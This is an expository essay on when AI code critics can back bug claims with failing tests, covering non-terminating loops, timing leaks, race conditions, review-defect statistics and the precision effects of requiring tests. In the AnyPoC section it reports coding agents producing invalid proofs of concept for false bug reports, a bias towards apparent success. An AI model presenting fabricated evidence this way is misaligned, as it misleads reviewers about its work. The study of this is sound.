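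A critic reviewing a new change is in the same position. It has the task description and the code, but no patch, because nobody has found the bug yet. Gemini's 69% therefore better indicates how often a model can write a test for a bug that a human reviewer has already explained than how often it can find and demonstrate a bug alone.

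## Which code defects can no failing test demonstrate?

A team that rejected every comment without a failing test would reject some correct ones. For some defects, no failing test can exist. Others have a test, but it counts as evidence only once someone decides what the code should do. Still others have a sound test that takes too long or fails too rarely for a reviewer to see it fail. A critic reporting one of these defects needs other evidence.

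### Programs that never finish

This function should count down to zero in twos and then stop:

```python
def count_down(n):
    while n != 0:
        n = n - 2
    return "done"
```

`count_down(6)` returns "done", but `count_down(5)` goes to 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on, without ever reaching zero. A test that calls `count_down(5)` never finishes, so it never fails. Stopping the test after an hour shows only that it hadn't finished by then.

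Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, explain why waiting can't settle the matter. They treat a run as an endless sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. They then distinguish two kinds of requirement:

- A *safety property* forbids something bad. If a run breaks it, some finite part of the run already rules out every acceptable continuation.
- A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. Every finite part of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

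The `/safedir2` test shows that the function violates a safety property, because nothing the function does after handing over the forbidden file can undo that. Termination is a liveness property. However long a program has been running, its next step could be its last. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives the example of a requirement that a variable *x* eventually equals 3, which nobody can say has been violated without seeing the entire infinite run.

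The claim that code gives the right result on every allowed input has a safety part, that any result it gives is right, and a liveness part, that it gives a result at all. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of individual runs can be split this way.

A finite run may be able to show the bug in a program that appears frozen. One such bug is deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other and neither can continue. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property. A critic can support a claim of deadlock with a trace, a record of what the program did, if the trace shows what each part holds and what it is waiting for.

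The critic can prove that a loop like the one in `count_down` never ends when *n* starts odd. Subtracting 2 keeps *n* odd, and zero is even, so *n* never reaches zero. A reader can check this proof in seconds without running the code.

Language models are better at recognising endless loops than at proving that they are endless. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if each of 2,328 C programs, taken from a competition for software verification tools, always stops. GPT-5 scored 0.97 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.96 at identifying the programs that can run forever, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also had to describe an endless path through the program as a graph, which a separate tool checked. Only about 41% of each model's correct answers that a program can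 run forever came with a graph that passed.

Most of the rejected graphs had the right format but the wrong content. The researchers used one checking tool, while the competition uses several, so they expect their results to be conservative. Both models date from 2025.

A simpler form of proof worked better on short programs. Sultan and colleagues asked models for a formula describing the inputs that make a program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct formula in 87% of attempts, compared with 80% for graphs. Its formulas were correct in 77% of attempts on another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products or squares.

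The scoring required a formula to cover every input that causes the problem, which is stricter than a code reviewer needs. For `count_down`, the full answer is "*n* is odd or negative". The answer "*n* is odd" would count as wrong because it leaves out −2, but it still correctly identifies a bug and gives the reviewer inputs to consider.

### Secrets that leak across several runs

Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It correctly rejects every wrong guess, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the password letter by letter. If each measurement is reliable, finding a password of eight lowercase letters takes at most 208 guesses (26 × 8) instead of about 209 billion (26⁸). According to *DALC-CT* (2026), Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that attackers could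 recover secret encryption keys by timing the calculations that used them.

No single run of this password check is wrong, and a rejection that takes three microseconds reveals nothing until somebody compares it with another. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use that term for requirements on a program's whole set of runs. One of their examples requires that two runs that look the same at the start to a user without access to secrets continue to look the same to that user. Showing a breach therefore takes a pair of runs. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) adds that single runs also can't settle questions of robustness, such as whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the result.

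Suppose a login page must not reveal which usernames exist, but answers "unknown user" to one name and "wrong password" to another. A single test can try both names and fail if the replies differ. Clarkson and Schneider describe a method called self-composition, which joins two copies of a program and checks a relationship between their results. If *k* finite runs are enough to expose every breach of a requirement, *k* copies turn the requirement into an ordinary safety property.

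Timing is harder to test because the same call takes a different time on each run. Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede (2016), in *Dude, is my code constant time?*, introduced a tool called dudect that uses statistics to deal with this. As the research group CRoCS describes the method, it runs the code repeatedly on two classes of secret input, records the times and tests whether the two sets of times differ. One option is Welch's *t*-test, which compares the averages:

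*t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)*

Here *m* is the average time for each class, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of runs. Suppose the averages are 1,002 and 1,000 nanoseconds, and both standard deviations are 50. With 100 runs of each class, *t* is about 0.3, which could easily arise by chance. With 100,000 runs and the same averages, *t* is about 9, which almost never arises by chance. Only the longer experiment provides evidence of the bug, which is present in both.

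A timing result applies to the machine and compiled program that the critic measured. *DALC-CT* warns that compilation can reintroduce timing differences that a programmer carefully removed from the source, so reading the source isn't enough. A real difference may also be too small for an attacker to measure over a noisy network. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the code is safe.

*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often avoid timing measurements because they consider the statistics unreliable, and offers a method with formal guarantees. *FreeSBee* (2026) combines a *t*-test on timing measurements with an analyser that compares a program's best-case and worst-case running times under a hardware model. The security company Trail of Bits, in its guide *constant time testing*, recommends running dudect routinely, using another tool to find the cause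 of any leak, and adding formal proof where the stakes are high. A critic could start more simply, by naming the line where the code stops early and two inputs whose running times should differ.

For some requirements, no finite collection of runs can demonstrate a violation. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a one-second limit on the average response time over all runs. Ten responses of 5 seconds each seem to violate the limit, but 90 more of 0.1 seconds each would bring the average down to 0.59 seconds. The best evidence is a benchmark that estimates the average by running the program on a realistic mix of requests.

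### Names, duplication and structure

If a developer replaces every variable name in a program with a meaningless one, the program normally gives the same results, so no test of those results can show that the new names are worse. The same is true of duplicated code and confusingly arranged functions.

These defects can still matter. A function called `is_valid` that returns true for invalid data may cause no trouble today because every existing caller allows for it. The next developer to use it will probably trust the name. Many complaints about form are nitpicks, but a reviewer can't identify which ones from the lack of a failing test.

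The right evidence depends on the complaint. If the team has a written rule about names, the critic can cite it. For duplication, the critic can point to the copies and describe a likely change that would require editing all of them. Suppose a shop's program contains its 20% tax rate in four places. If the rate rises to 21% and a developer updates only three of them, the receipt and invoice may show different amounts of tax, and a test can detect the mismatch. Before then, the critic can only argue that somebody is likely to miss one. The reviewer must judge how likely that is and whether preventing it is worth the work.

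### When someone must first decide what the code should do

The encryption program in which McAleese and colleagues warn of at least one hallucinated bug also shows how a test can depend on an unwritten requirement. A participant in Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, wrote it. The task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt a string with a given key and one to decrypt it with the same key. The participant's program, slightly shortened and with clearer variable names, was:

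```python
def encrypt(message, key):
    aes = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, _ = aes.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return ciphertext, aes.nonce

def decrypt(package, key):
    ciphertext, nonce = package
    aes = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX, nonce=nonce)
    return aes.decrypt(ciphertext)
```

The method `encrypt_and_digest` returns the encrypted message and an authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect whether anyone has altered the message. The program assigns the tag to `_`, a Python convention for a value that the programmer doesn't need, and never uses it. CriticGPT commented that skipping the tag leaves the message's integrity and authenticity unchecked. A critic that wrote tests could have attached this one:

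```python
def test_rejects_altered_message():
    key = bytes(16)
    ciphertext, *rest = encrypt(b"pay Bob 100", key)
    altered = bytearray(ciphertext)
    altered[8] ^= 8          # turns the "1" into a "9"
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        decrypt((bytes(altered), *rest), key)
```

This form of encryption combines each byte of the message with a secret byte, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. The test changes one bit without using the key. The program then decrypts the message as "pay Bob 900" and raises no error, so the test fails every time. The variable `rest` holds whatever else `encrypt` returns, so the test will still run if a developer fixes the code by adding the tag to the result.

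The failure shows that the program accepts altered messages. It's a bug only if the program was supposed to reject them, and the task doesn't mention tampering. If another part of the system already checks each message for changes, the missing tag may do no harm.

Perry and colleagues graded correctness and security separately. They counted a solution as correct if it could encrypt and decrypt messages of any length, and as only partially secure if it didn't authenticate them. Among participants who had an AI assistant, 67% wrote a correct solution, but only 21% wrote one that was also secure. All participants had heard at the start that the problems were security-related, which someone who read only the task wouldn't know.

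The `/safedir` task, from the same study, includes an explicit security requirement, so a test for it has an oracle that the encryption test lacks. Perry and colleagues say that this also makes correctness and security hard to separate for that task.

A critic can still show the encryption test to the program's owner and ask whether `decrypt` should refuse an altered message. The change from 100 to 900 makes the consequences clear, even to someone who has never heard of an authentication tag. If the owner says yes, the test becomes valid as written. Until then, the critic shouldn't present it as proof of a bug.

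Sometimes a written rule settles the question better than a test could. Another task in the study was to sign a message with a secret key so that others could confirm who had sent it. The most common mistake among participants with an AI assistant was choosing a library with an unsafe source of random numbers. A signature made with poor randomness can pass every validity check. One participant wrote tests for an insecure solution, saw them pass and submitted it. Perry and colleagues note that the assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation describes them as insecure. A critic could quote that warning, and the reader could confirm it without knowing any cryptography.

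### Failures that are rare or slow to appear

Suppose two customers try to buy the last ticket at the same moment. Each request reads that one ticket is left, each subtracts one, and both customers get a ticket. This is a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations happen. If the second request usually arrives after the first has finished, a test of the two requests will nearly always pass despite the bug.

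If the test fails in one run out of 1,000 and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is:

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, 0.999ⁿ must be at most 0.05:

*n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2*

A reviewer therefore needs 2,995 runs. As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the failure rate.

| Runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
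| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | 95.0% |
| 4,603 | 99.0% |

2,995 runs take about 50 minutes if each takes a second, but about three weeks on one machine if each takes ten minutes. The runs also may not be independent. A race that appears only on a busy server might never appear on a reviewer's laptop, however many times the reviewer repeats the test.

Confirming a repair is just as slow. Suppose a developer's change lowers the failure rate to one in 10,000 instead of zero. The test would still pass 2,995 times in a row about 74% of the time, and the developer might well conclude that the bug was gone. A single failure among thousands of runs is weak evidence of a race if a network problem could also have caused the failure.

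A critic can often make a test for a race condition fail every time by controlling the order of events. For example, when two ticket requests conflict, the test can pause the first after it reads the number of tickets, let the second finish, and then let the first continue. The developer may need to add a place in the code where the test can pause the request. If that isn't practical, a trace of one failed run can show that both requests read the number before either changed it.

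If the critic has neither a controlled test nor a trace, it has to argue that the order is possible, and the reader should check that argument carefully. Sultan and colleagues found that GPT-5's mistakes about termination were concentrated in programs that run several tasks at once, while its failure rate on simpler loops was close to zero. Results for CriticGPT offer little guidance because McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, and the lines involved in a race are often far apart.

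A failure under heavy load may be certain but take too long to reproduce. Suppose a program finds duplicate records by comparing every record with every other. It takes 0.5 seconds for 10,000 records, 2 seconds for 20,000 and 8 seconds for 40,000. Each doubling of the records quadruples the time, so 10 million records would take nearly six days. Few reviewers would run that test, but they can repeat the three small measurements in under 11 seconds. The prediction assumes that the pattern continues, and the critic can support that assumption by pointing to the loop that compares every pair.

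Some failures that take weeks to appear can be tested quickly. A program that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number runs out of values after 49.7 days, and the count returns to zero. If the code lets a test set the counter, the test can start one second before the limit. A reviewer has no similar shortcut for a failure that occurs only on a phone model they don't have. The critic can supply a crash log from an affected device, with the exact model and software version, so that someone who has that phone can try to reproduce the failure.

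### How far a better oracle helps

A better oracle would expose some bugs that ordinary tests miss. In Perry and colleagues' study, one participant accepted C code that reserved too little memory to hold the end of a piece of text. The participant's tests didn't find the mistake, because C programs can write past the end of the memory they reserved and still print the right answer. A memory checker, which stops a program when it does this, can turn the same run into a clear failure.

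Deadlines similarly let a test catch programs that never respond. In *Safety versus Liveness*, Lamport remarks that nothing really runs forever and calls infinite runs a convenient abstraction. Users usually want an answer within some number of seconds, and a test can show that a program missed that limit. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the longest response time is a safety property, although a limit on the average isn't.

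But a test with a deadline shows only that a call didn't finish in time, not that it would never finish. With a limit of one second, `count_down(5)` fails because it loops forever, but `count_down(1000000000000)` also fails, even though it would return "done" after several hours. If the specification sets no time limit, somebody must choose one, and a reader who disagrees with the choice can reject the test. The proof that an odd number never reaches zero doesn't depend on a deadline.

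The encryption program has no oracle until its owner decides what the program must do, and no tool can make that decision for the owner. Everyone already knows the right result for the ticket race, so a critic needs better control over the order of events.

Tools can also check the form of code by reading the source instead of running it. For example, a team might have a tool reject functions longer than 50 lines. This gives the critic something definite to report, but the rule only approximates what the team wants. A developer could satisfy it by cutting a confusing 60-line function in half and naming the pieces `part1` and `part2`, and a reviewer would still have to explain in words why the code is hard to follow.

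## How often do real bugs come without a demonstrating test?

A team that accepts only comments with a failing test needs to know how many real problems it will turn away. Researchers have no single figure for this because they have counted different things, including defects found in review, bug reports, crashes and repairs. Tests are also missing for different reasons. A test may be impossible, as for a misleading variable name, or somebody may have looked for one and failed, or nobody may have tried.

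### What human reviewers find

Most of the defects that human reviewers find don't make the program behave wrongly. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software, which found 388 defects, and 23 reviews by university students, which found 371. They classed a defect as functional if it might cause a failure when the code ran, and as an "evolvability" defect if it made the code harder to understand or change, such as a poor name or duplicated code. With false alarms removed, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's total and 85% of the students'.

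A failing test can't demonstrate an evolvability defect, so at most 23% of the company's real defects could have come with one. The true share is probably lower, because the functional group includes timing problems and the researchers also put doubtful cases there. But the developers had already tested their code before review, which would have removed some of the bugs that tests expose most easily, so a critic that reads untested code may find a larger share of functional bugs.

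Other studies found similar proportions. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Siy and Votta's earlier study of 130 inspections, where 60% of findings were evolvability defects, 18% were functional defects and 22% were false alarms. Without the false alarms, the evolvability share is again 77%. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two projects and found a 75 to 25 ratio of evolvability to functional changes. All these studies count what reviewers noticed, so they don't show what share of all the defects in a program a test could expose. A confusing name may be easier to notice than a bug that affects one input in a thousand.

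Rejecting the evolvability comments could slow later work on the code. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, developers worked on two systems that did the same thing but differed in structure. Adding a feature took 28% longer in the poorly structured system, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

### Turning review comments into tests

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out that hidden unit tests can check generated code, and argues that a review comment "has no such test". That is too strong. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* set out to write such tests for 1,313 comments by human reviewers and succeeded for some of them:

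| Stage | Comments left | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,313 | 100% |
| Specific and verifiable, according to a language model | 595 | 45% |
| Turned into a test that fails before the repair and passes after it | 481 | 37% |
| A coding agent could repair the code using the comment | 234 | 18% |
| The test runs the code | 42 | 3% |

GPT-5.2 discarded 718 comments at the start, the largest loss in the process. Many review comments are questions, thanks or praise, and others raise concerns that a test can't reliably check. The researchers don't say how many of the 718 were of each kind, so 718 isn't a count of real defects without tests.

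GPT-5.2 then had up to three attempts to write a test for each remaining comment, and failed for 114 of them. Typical problems were wrong imports, errors when the test ran, and checks that gave the same result before and after the repair. A better model might have succeeded on some of these. The next 247 comments had a working test but dropped out because the coding agent, given only the reviewer's comment, couldn't make the test pass. That has little to do with whether a bug can be demonstrated.

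Most of the 234 surviving tests inspect the source text and have no input, so they are not failing tests in the sense used so far. In one case, a reviewer worried that a 200-character database field would run out of space and suggested the `TextField` type. The test checks whether the code contains `TextField`. It could have tried to save a longer text instead, so a bug can have a counterexample even when its test only checks the source text.

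Only 42 of the final 234 tests call the code and check what it does. One gives the input `[1]` to a function that checks keyboard layouts for a chat program, which crashes when it should return `False`. At the same rate, about 86 of the 481 tests would be of this kind, or 7% of all the comments. This is a minimum, since the model could inspect the source even when it could have run the code.

### Reports that developers can't reproduce

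Bug reports usually come from people who have seen the program go wrong, but *Issue2Test* (2025) observes that the reports rarely include a runnable test. Developers therefore start by trying to reproduce the failure. In *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (2014), Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah collected 188,319 reports from five open-source projects and one company, excluding those marked as invalid or duplicates. Developers had marked 32,124 of them (17%) as non-reproducible at least once. The rate ranged from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox.

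The researchers read 1,643 of these reports to find out why:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Another repair had probably removed the bug already | 45% |
| The reporter's computer, settings or software differed | 24% |
| The report lacked information | 14% |
| The reporter and the developers expected different behaviour | 12% |
| The failure came and went | 3% |
| Other | 2% |

These shares describe the sample better than they describe bug reports in general, because the sample included all 643 of the company's non-reproducible reports but only 200 from each open-source project. Even so, few of the reasons suggest that a test was impossible. For most of these reports, a developer with the right version of the program, the right settings or a fuller description might have seen the failure.

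Some of the reports didn't describe real bugs, particularly where people disagreed about what the program should do, but others certainly did. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues recall a report to Facebook about a flaw that let anyone post on other people's walls. Facebook's engineers set the report aside because it didn't contain enough detail to reproduce the problem. In the six projects, developers later marked 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. The researchers checked 120 of those and found that in about two thirds, developers had reproduced the bug and changed the code.

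### Kernel crashes without a reproducer

Google's syzbot gives a cleaner count, because each of its reports begins with a machine-recorded crash. It tests the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of generated inputs. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Syzbot BoF* that it has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017. Google aims to supply a C program that reproduces each bug, but according to its documentation, syzbot sometimes can't extract a reproducer of any kind.

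*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on kernel bugs, examined 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed. Of these, 26.7% had no reproducer of any kind, and 33% had none in C. A rule that rejected reports without a reproducer would have excluded about 1,850 of these bugs. The share without a reproducer may be higher among all real syzbot bugs, since such bugs are probably harder to fix and so less likely to be in the count.

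Only 7% of bugs in media drivers lacked a reproducer, compared with 31–32% in the core networking code and in BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. Data races almost never had a reproducer, because replaying the operations one after another doesn't recreate the original timing.

Without a reproducer, developers also lose an automatic way to check a repair. In May 2026, a developer asked syzbot to test a particular kernel version, and it replied, "This crash does not have a reproducer. I cannot test it."

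A bug report's reproducer may not work for someone else. *ARVO* (2024), a project that rebuilds old vulnerabilities, sampled 144 syzbot reports that came with reproducers. It set aside 44 because the kernel versions they referred to were no longer reachable from the main source. Of the other 100, 20 built but didn't crash, mostly because they involved race conditions.

AI critics usually report bugs without having seen a crash. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, took 100 recent reviews in which Sashiko, Google's AI reviewer for kernel changes, had described a problem in words. Their system, ReproCue, tried to write a reproducer for each one. A reproducer counted only if it made the kernel fail in the way the review described. ReproCue succeeded for 49 of the 100 reviews.

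Some of the 51 reviews may have been wrong, but failure to find a reproducer is weak evidence of that. Wu and colleagues also tried ReproCue on 100 bugs that somebody had already triggered, and it reproduced only 64. The test environment is often the obstacle. Of the 100 reviews, 61 needed something other than the standard test machine, such as a different type of processor or special Bluetooth software.

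The number of bugs without a reproducer therefore depends on the tool used to look for one. On the same 100 reviews, an earlier AI system, which the researchers had to rebuild from its published description, produced 10 matching reproducers. A fuzzer aimed at the suspect code, given 24 hours per review, produced nine. Someone with only those tools would have concluded that about 90% of the reports had no reproducer.

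### Fixes that arrive without a test

Developers often don't write a test even when one would be easy. A null-pointer exception, which occurs when a Java program tries to use a missing value, normally stops the program, so a test needs little more than the input that causes it. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) analysed developers' 2024 fixes for such errors at the company that runs the repair system Passerine. Only 39% of the fixes added or changed a test to reproduce the error. Developers at the same company who reviewed AI-written fixes strongly preferred them to come with a test.

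The other 61% includes some bugs that did have a failing test, because when an existing test catches a bug, the developer can repair the code and leave the tests alone. *The Co-Evolution of Test Maintenance and Code Maintenance* (2017) offers this as one explanation for its finding that bug fixes involved test changes less often than other kinds of work.

Broader counts are less informative because they mix bug fixes with new features and other changes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 49.6% of 4,387 pull requests in which AI agents changed a program's code also changed tests. *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021) cites a finding by Gousios and colleagues that 33% of pull requests in 291 projects included tests, before AI agents were in use. Gousios and colleagues also found that including tests did not affect whether a project accepted the change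 or how long it took to decide, so contributors had little to gain from writing them.

Defects4J is a widely used collection of real Java bugs, each with a failing test. *Back to the Future!* (2023) found that developers had often written that test while repairing the bug, adding a new test in 63% of the cases it examined and a new check inside an existing test in 14%. Many of these bugs therefore had no failing test before the repair, when a critic would have had to make its case.

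### What bug collections leave out

Researchers who build bug collections need an automatic way to tell whether a repair works, so they usually include only bugs with a failing test. *GitBug-Actions* (2023), a tool for building such collections, requires the faulty version to fail at least one test and the repaired version to pass them all. Defects4J and SWE-bench also require a test that fails before the repair and passes after it.

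This creates a selection effect. If a collection admits a share *a* of real bugs, and a model can demonstrate a share *s* of those and a share *u* of the rest, its success on all real bugs is:

*a × s + (1 − a) × u*

A benchmark measures only *s*. Suppose it includes 40% of real bugs and a model writes a valid failing test for 70% of those. The model's success rate on all real bugs could then be anywhere from 28%, if it demonstrates none of the others, to 88%, if it demonstrates them all. Where it falls in that range depends on why the tests are missing. If the excluded bugs are data races, the true figure may be close to 28%. If they are ordinary crashes that developers didn't bother to write tests for, the model might do about as well on them as on the rest, and 70% would be a fair estimate.

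Filters can remove a large part of a bug collection. *SyzRetrospector* (2024), a study of how syzbot finds bugs, started with 1,159 bugs and kept 559. Many of the dropped bugs wouldn't reproduce even with their reproducers, and others wouldn't build.

Wu and colleagues lost even more bugs when they prepared ReproCue. They gathered 806 past kernel bugs for it to learn from, but their AI agents reproduced only 317 (39%). The agents reproduced 97 of 162 file system bugs but only 9 of 203 memory management bugs. ReproCue later scored 64 out of 100 on bugs with a confirmed way to trigger them. That easier selection may explain part of the improvement, although ReproCue could also draw on lessons from the 317 successes.

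The table sets the main counts side by side. They can't be averaged, because each describes a different population.

| Source | Population | Share without a test | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Real defects found in review | At least 77% (company), 85% (students) | Impossible |
| *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* | Changes made during review | About 75% | Impossible |
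| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | 1,313 human review comments | 63% | Impossible or not found; many comments report no defect |
| Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues | 188,319 bug reports | 17% marked non-reproducible | Not found; some were not bugs |
| *SoK* | 6,946 fixed kernel bugs | 26.7% | Not found |
| Wu and colleagues | 806 past kernel bugs | 61% | Not found |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 AI reviews of kernel changes | 51% | Not found; some reviews may be wrong |
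| *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* | Developers' fixes for null-pointer errors | 61% | Probably not attempted, or an existing test already failed |

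## What happens to hallucinated bugs when a test is required?

Requiring a test excludes some real bugs from the critique, so the rule is worthwhile only if it also excludes hallucinated ones. It does so when the critic can't produce a failing test and drops the claim. But the critic may instead write a test that fails for the wrong reason, which makes the false claim look proven to the reader.

With the `/safedir` function, the same false claim can go either way. Suppose a critic believes that the function crashes on relative paths such as `notes.txt`, and writes this test:

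```python
def test_accepts_relative_path():
    get_file_object("notes.txt")
```

If the critic runs the test from inside `/safedir`, the function expands the path to `/safedir/notes.txt` and raises no exception, so the test passes and the critic has nothing to report. If the critic runs it from `/home/ana`, the path becomes `/home/ana/notes.txt`, the function raises `FileAccessError`, and pytest reports a failure. The function correctly refused a file outside the permitted directory, but a critic that predicted a crash can now cite the exception as evidence of a bug.

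*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for security flaws with AI agents. Ten agents unanimously endorsed a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that didn't exist, and a single test refuted it. In another case, a program meant to expose a leak in a library wrongly confirmed the leak by detecting a value it had computed itself. One person ran the search without controlled comparisons, so it can't show how often tests refute false claims or wrongly confirm them.

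### When the requirement improves precision

Let *p* be the share of a critic's claims that are real. Let *v* be the share of real claims for which the critic produces a failing test, and *f* the share of false claims for which it does. If a team discards every claim without a test, the precision of the remaining claims is:

*precision = pv / (pv + (1 − p)f)*

Here is an invented example with 100 claims, where *p* = 0.4, *v* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2:

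| | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Claims with a failing test | 20 | 12 | 62.5% |

Precision rises by more than half, but the team loses 20 of the 40 real bugs. Precision improves only if *v* exceeds *f*. If the two are equal, the team throws away real and false claims in the same proportion, so it sees fewer bugs and precision stays at 40%.

The odds that a claim is real make the calculation simpler:

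*odds with a test = p / (1 − p) × v / f*

In the example, the odds start at 2 to 3 and *v/f* is 2.5, so the odds become 5 to 3. For 80% precision, or odds of 4 to 1, *v* would have to be six times *f*. Both *v* = 0.6 with *f* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.3 with *f* = 0.05 give that ratio, but the second combination would keep only half as many real bugs.

The more tests a critic tries, the more likely it is to get a false failure, where a test fails because its expected result is wrong. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), language models wrote tests for 895 functions, and 623 of the 14,320 results (4.4%) were false failures. If a critic wrote ten such tests for a correct function and kept any that failed, it would have a 36% chance of at least one false failure, assuming the mistakes were independent. A critic that looks for awkward inputs may do worse, since UTGen's developers found that small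 models made more mistakes about the expected result when they tried to break a program.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by language models. Of these, 28 checked for behaviour that the specification did not require, 19 used the wrong function or programming interface, and 7 used inputs outside the allowed limits.

A critic can't treat every error message as confirmation of a bug. In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) classified 435 failed attempts by AI tools to reproduce real bugs. Some failures were unrelated to the reported bug. In one, pytest stopped before running any tests because it didn't recognise a command-line option. In another, the test expected two names in the opposite order from the program's.

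### Measuring the two rates

One experiment provides estimates of both *v* and *f*. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 96 real bug reports and 96 false ones about seven large programs, including Chromium, Firefox and SQLite. An AI bug finder had written half the reports in each group, and people had submitted the rest to the projects. For each report, the agent had to produce a proof of concept, such as a script or crafted input that triggers the bug, or say that it couldn't. The researchers then checked every proof of concept by hand.

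They tested two ordinary coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and their own system, AnyPoC, which ran on the same two models as those agents. Half the reports were real, so precision before any filtering was 50%. The last column gives precision among the reports that came with a proof of concept, valid or not.

| System | Real reports with a proof of concept | Of these, valid | False reports with a proof of concept | Precision |
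|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 94 | 43 | 92 | 51% |
| AnyPoC (Opus 4.5) | 68 | 62 | 14 | 83% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 87 | 47 | 82 | 51% |
| AnyPoC (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 63 | 61 | 4 | 94% |

Asking the ordinary agents for a proof of concept barely improved precision, because they produced one for almost every report, real or false. Some of the invalid ones were separate programs that only imitated the software, and others stopped with an unrelated error. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards apparent success.

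AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. An analyser first compares the bug report with the source code and documentation. A generator then writes the proof of concept and reruns it to record the evidence. Finally, a checker that can't see the generator's reasoning specifies what result would confirm the bug, such as a particular error from a memory checker, and then runs the proof of concept in a fresh environment. It also assesses whether a real user or attacker could create the same conditions. With Opus 4.5, the process costs $5.02 per report, about twice the $2.42 for an ordinary agent.

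Most of the false reports that AnyPoC rejected never reached the test-writing stage. Averaged over the two models, the analyser rejected 62.5 of them, the generator 18 and the checker 6.5. One report claimed that Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, broke the rules of the Rust language by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The analyser compared two versions of Rust's documentation and found that the rule had changed. Much of the improvement therefore came from careful reading before the test, and a team that only added a test requirement probably wouldn't get the same result.

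The sample also favours AnyPoC, because the researchers took the AI-written false reports from those AnyPoC had already rejected during an earlier search. The human-written reports don't have this problem, and *v* was still much larger than *f* among them. With Opus 4.5, AnyPoC produced a proof of concept for 29 of 48 real reports and 8 of 48 false ones. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it did so for 27 of the real reports and 1 of the false ones.

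Real reports are usually much scarcer than in this sample. AnyPoC's own bug finder produced roughly 2,700 reports, which led to 121 new bugs. If 5% of reports were real and AnyPoC's rates on the full sample stayed the same, about 20% of the reports that passed the filter would be real with Opus 4.5, and about 45% with GPT-5.2-Codex.

A team can reverse the burden of proof and discard a claim only when there is evidence against it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, which applies this rule to warnings about possible bugs. A language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the suspect code, and an analysis tool called Eva checks whether the reported error can occur. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs, which raised precision from 20% to 41%. Because this approach keeps bugs that nobody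 can yet demonstrate, it also keeps some false alarms.

### Meta's just-in-time tests

The system at Meta starts with a test instead of a critic's claim. It writes tests for a proposed change and looks for weak catches that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 generated tests, of which 231 (1%) were weak catches:

| How the system wrote the tests | Tests | Weak catches | Share |
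|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded from other work after failing on the new code | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| For the old code, with no further goal | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| For the old code, to cover more of it | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% |
| For the old code, to detect artificial bugs | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| To tell the new code from the old | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Aimed at the change's intent | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

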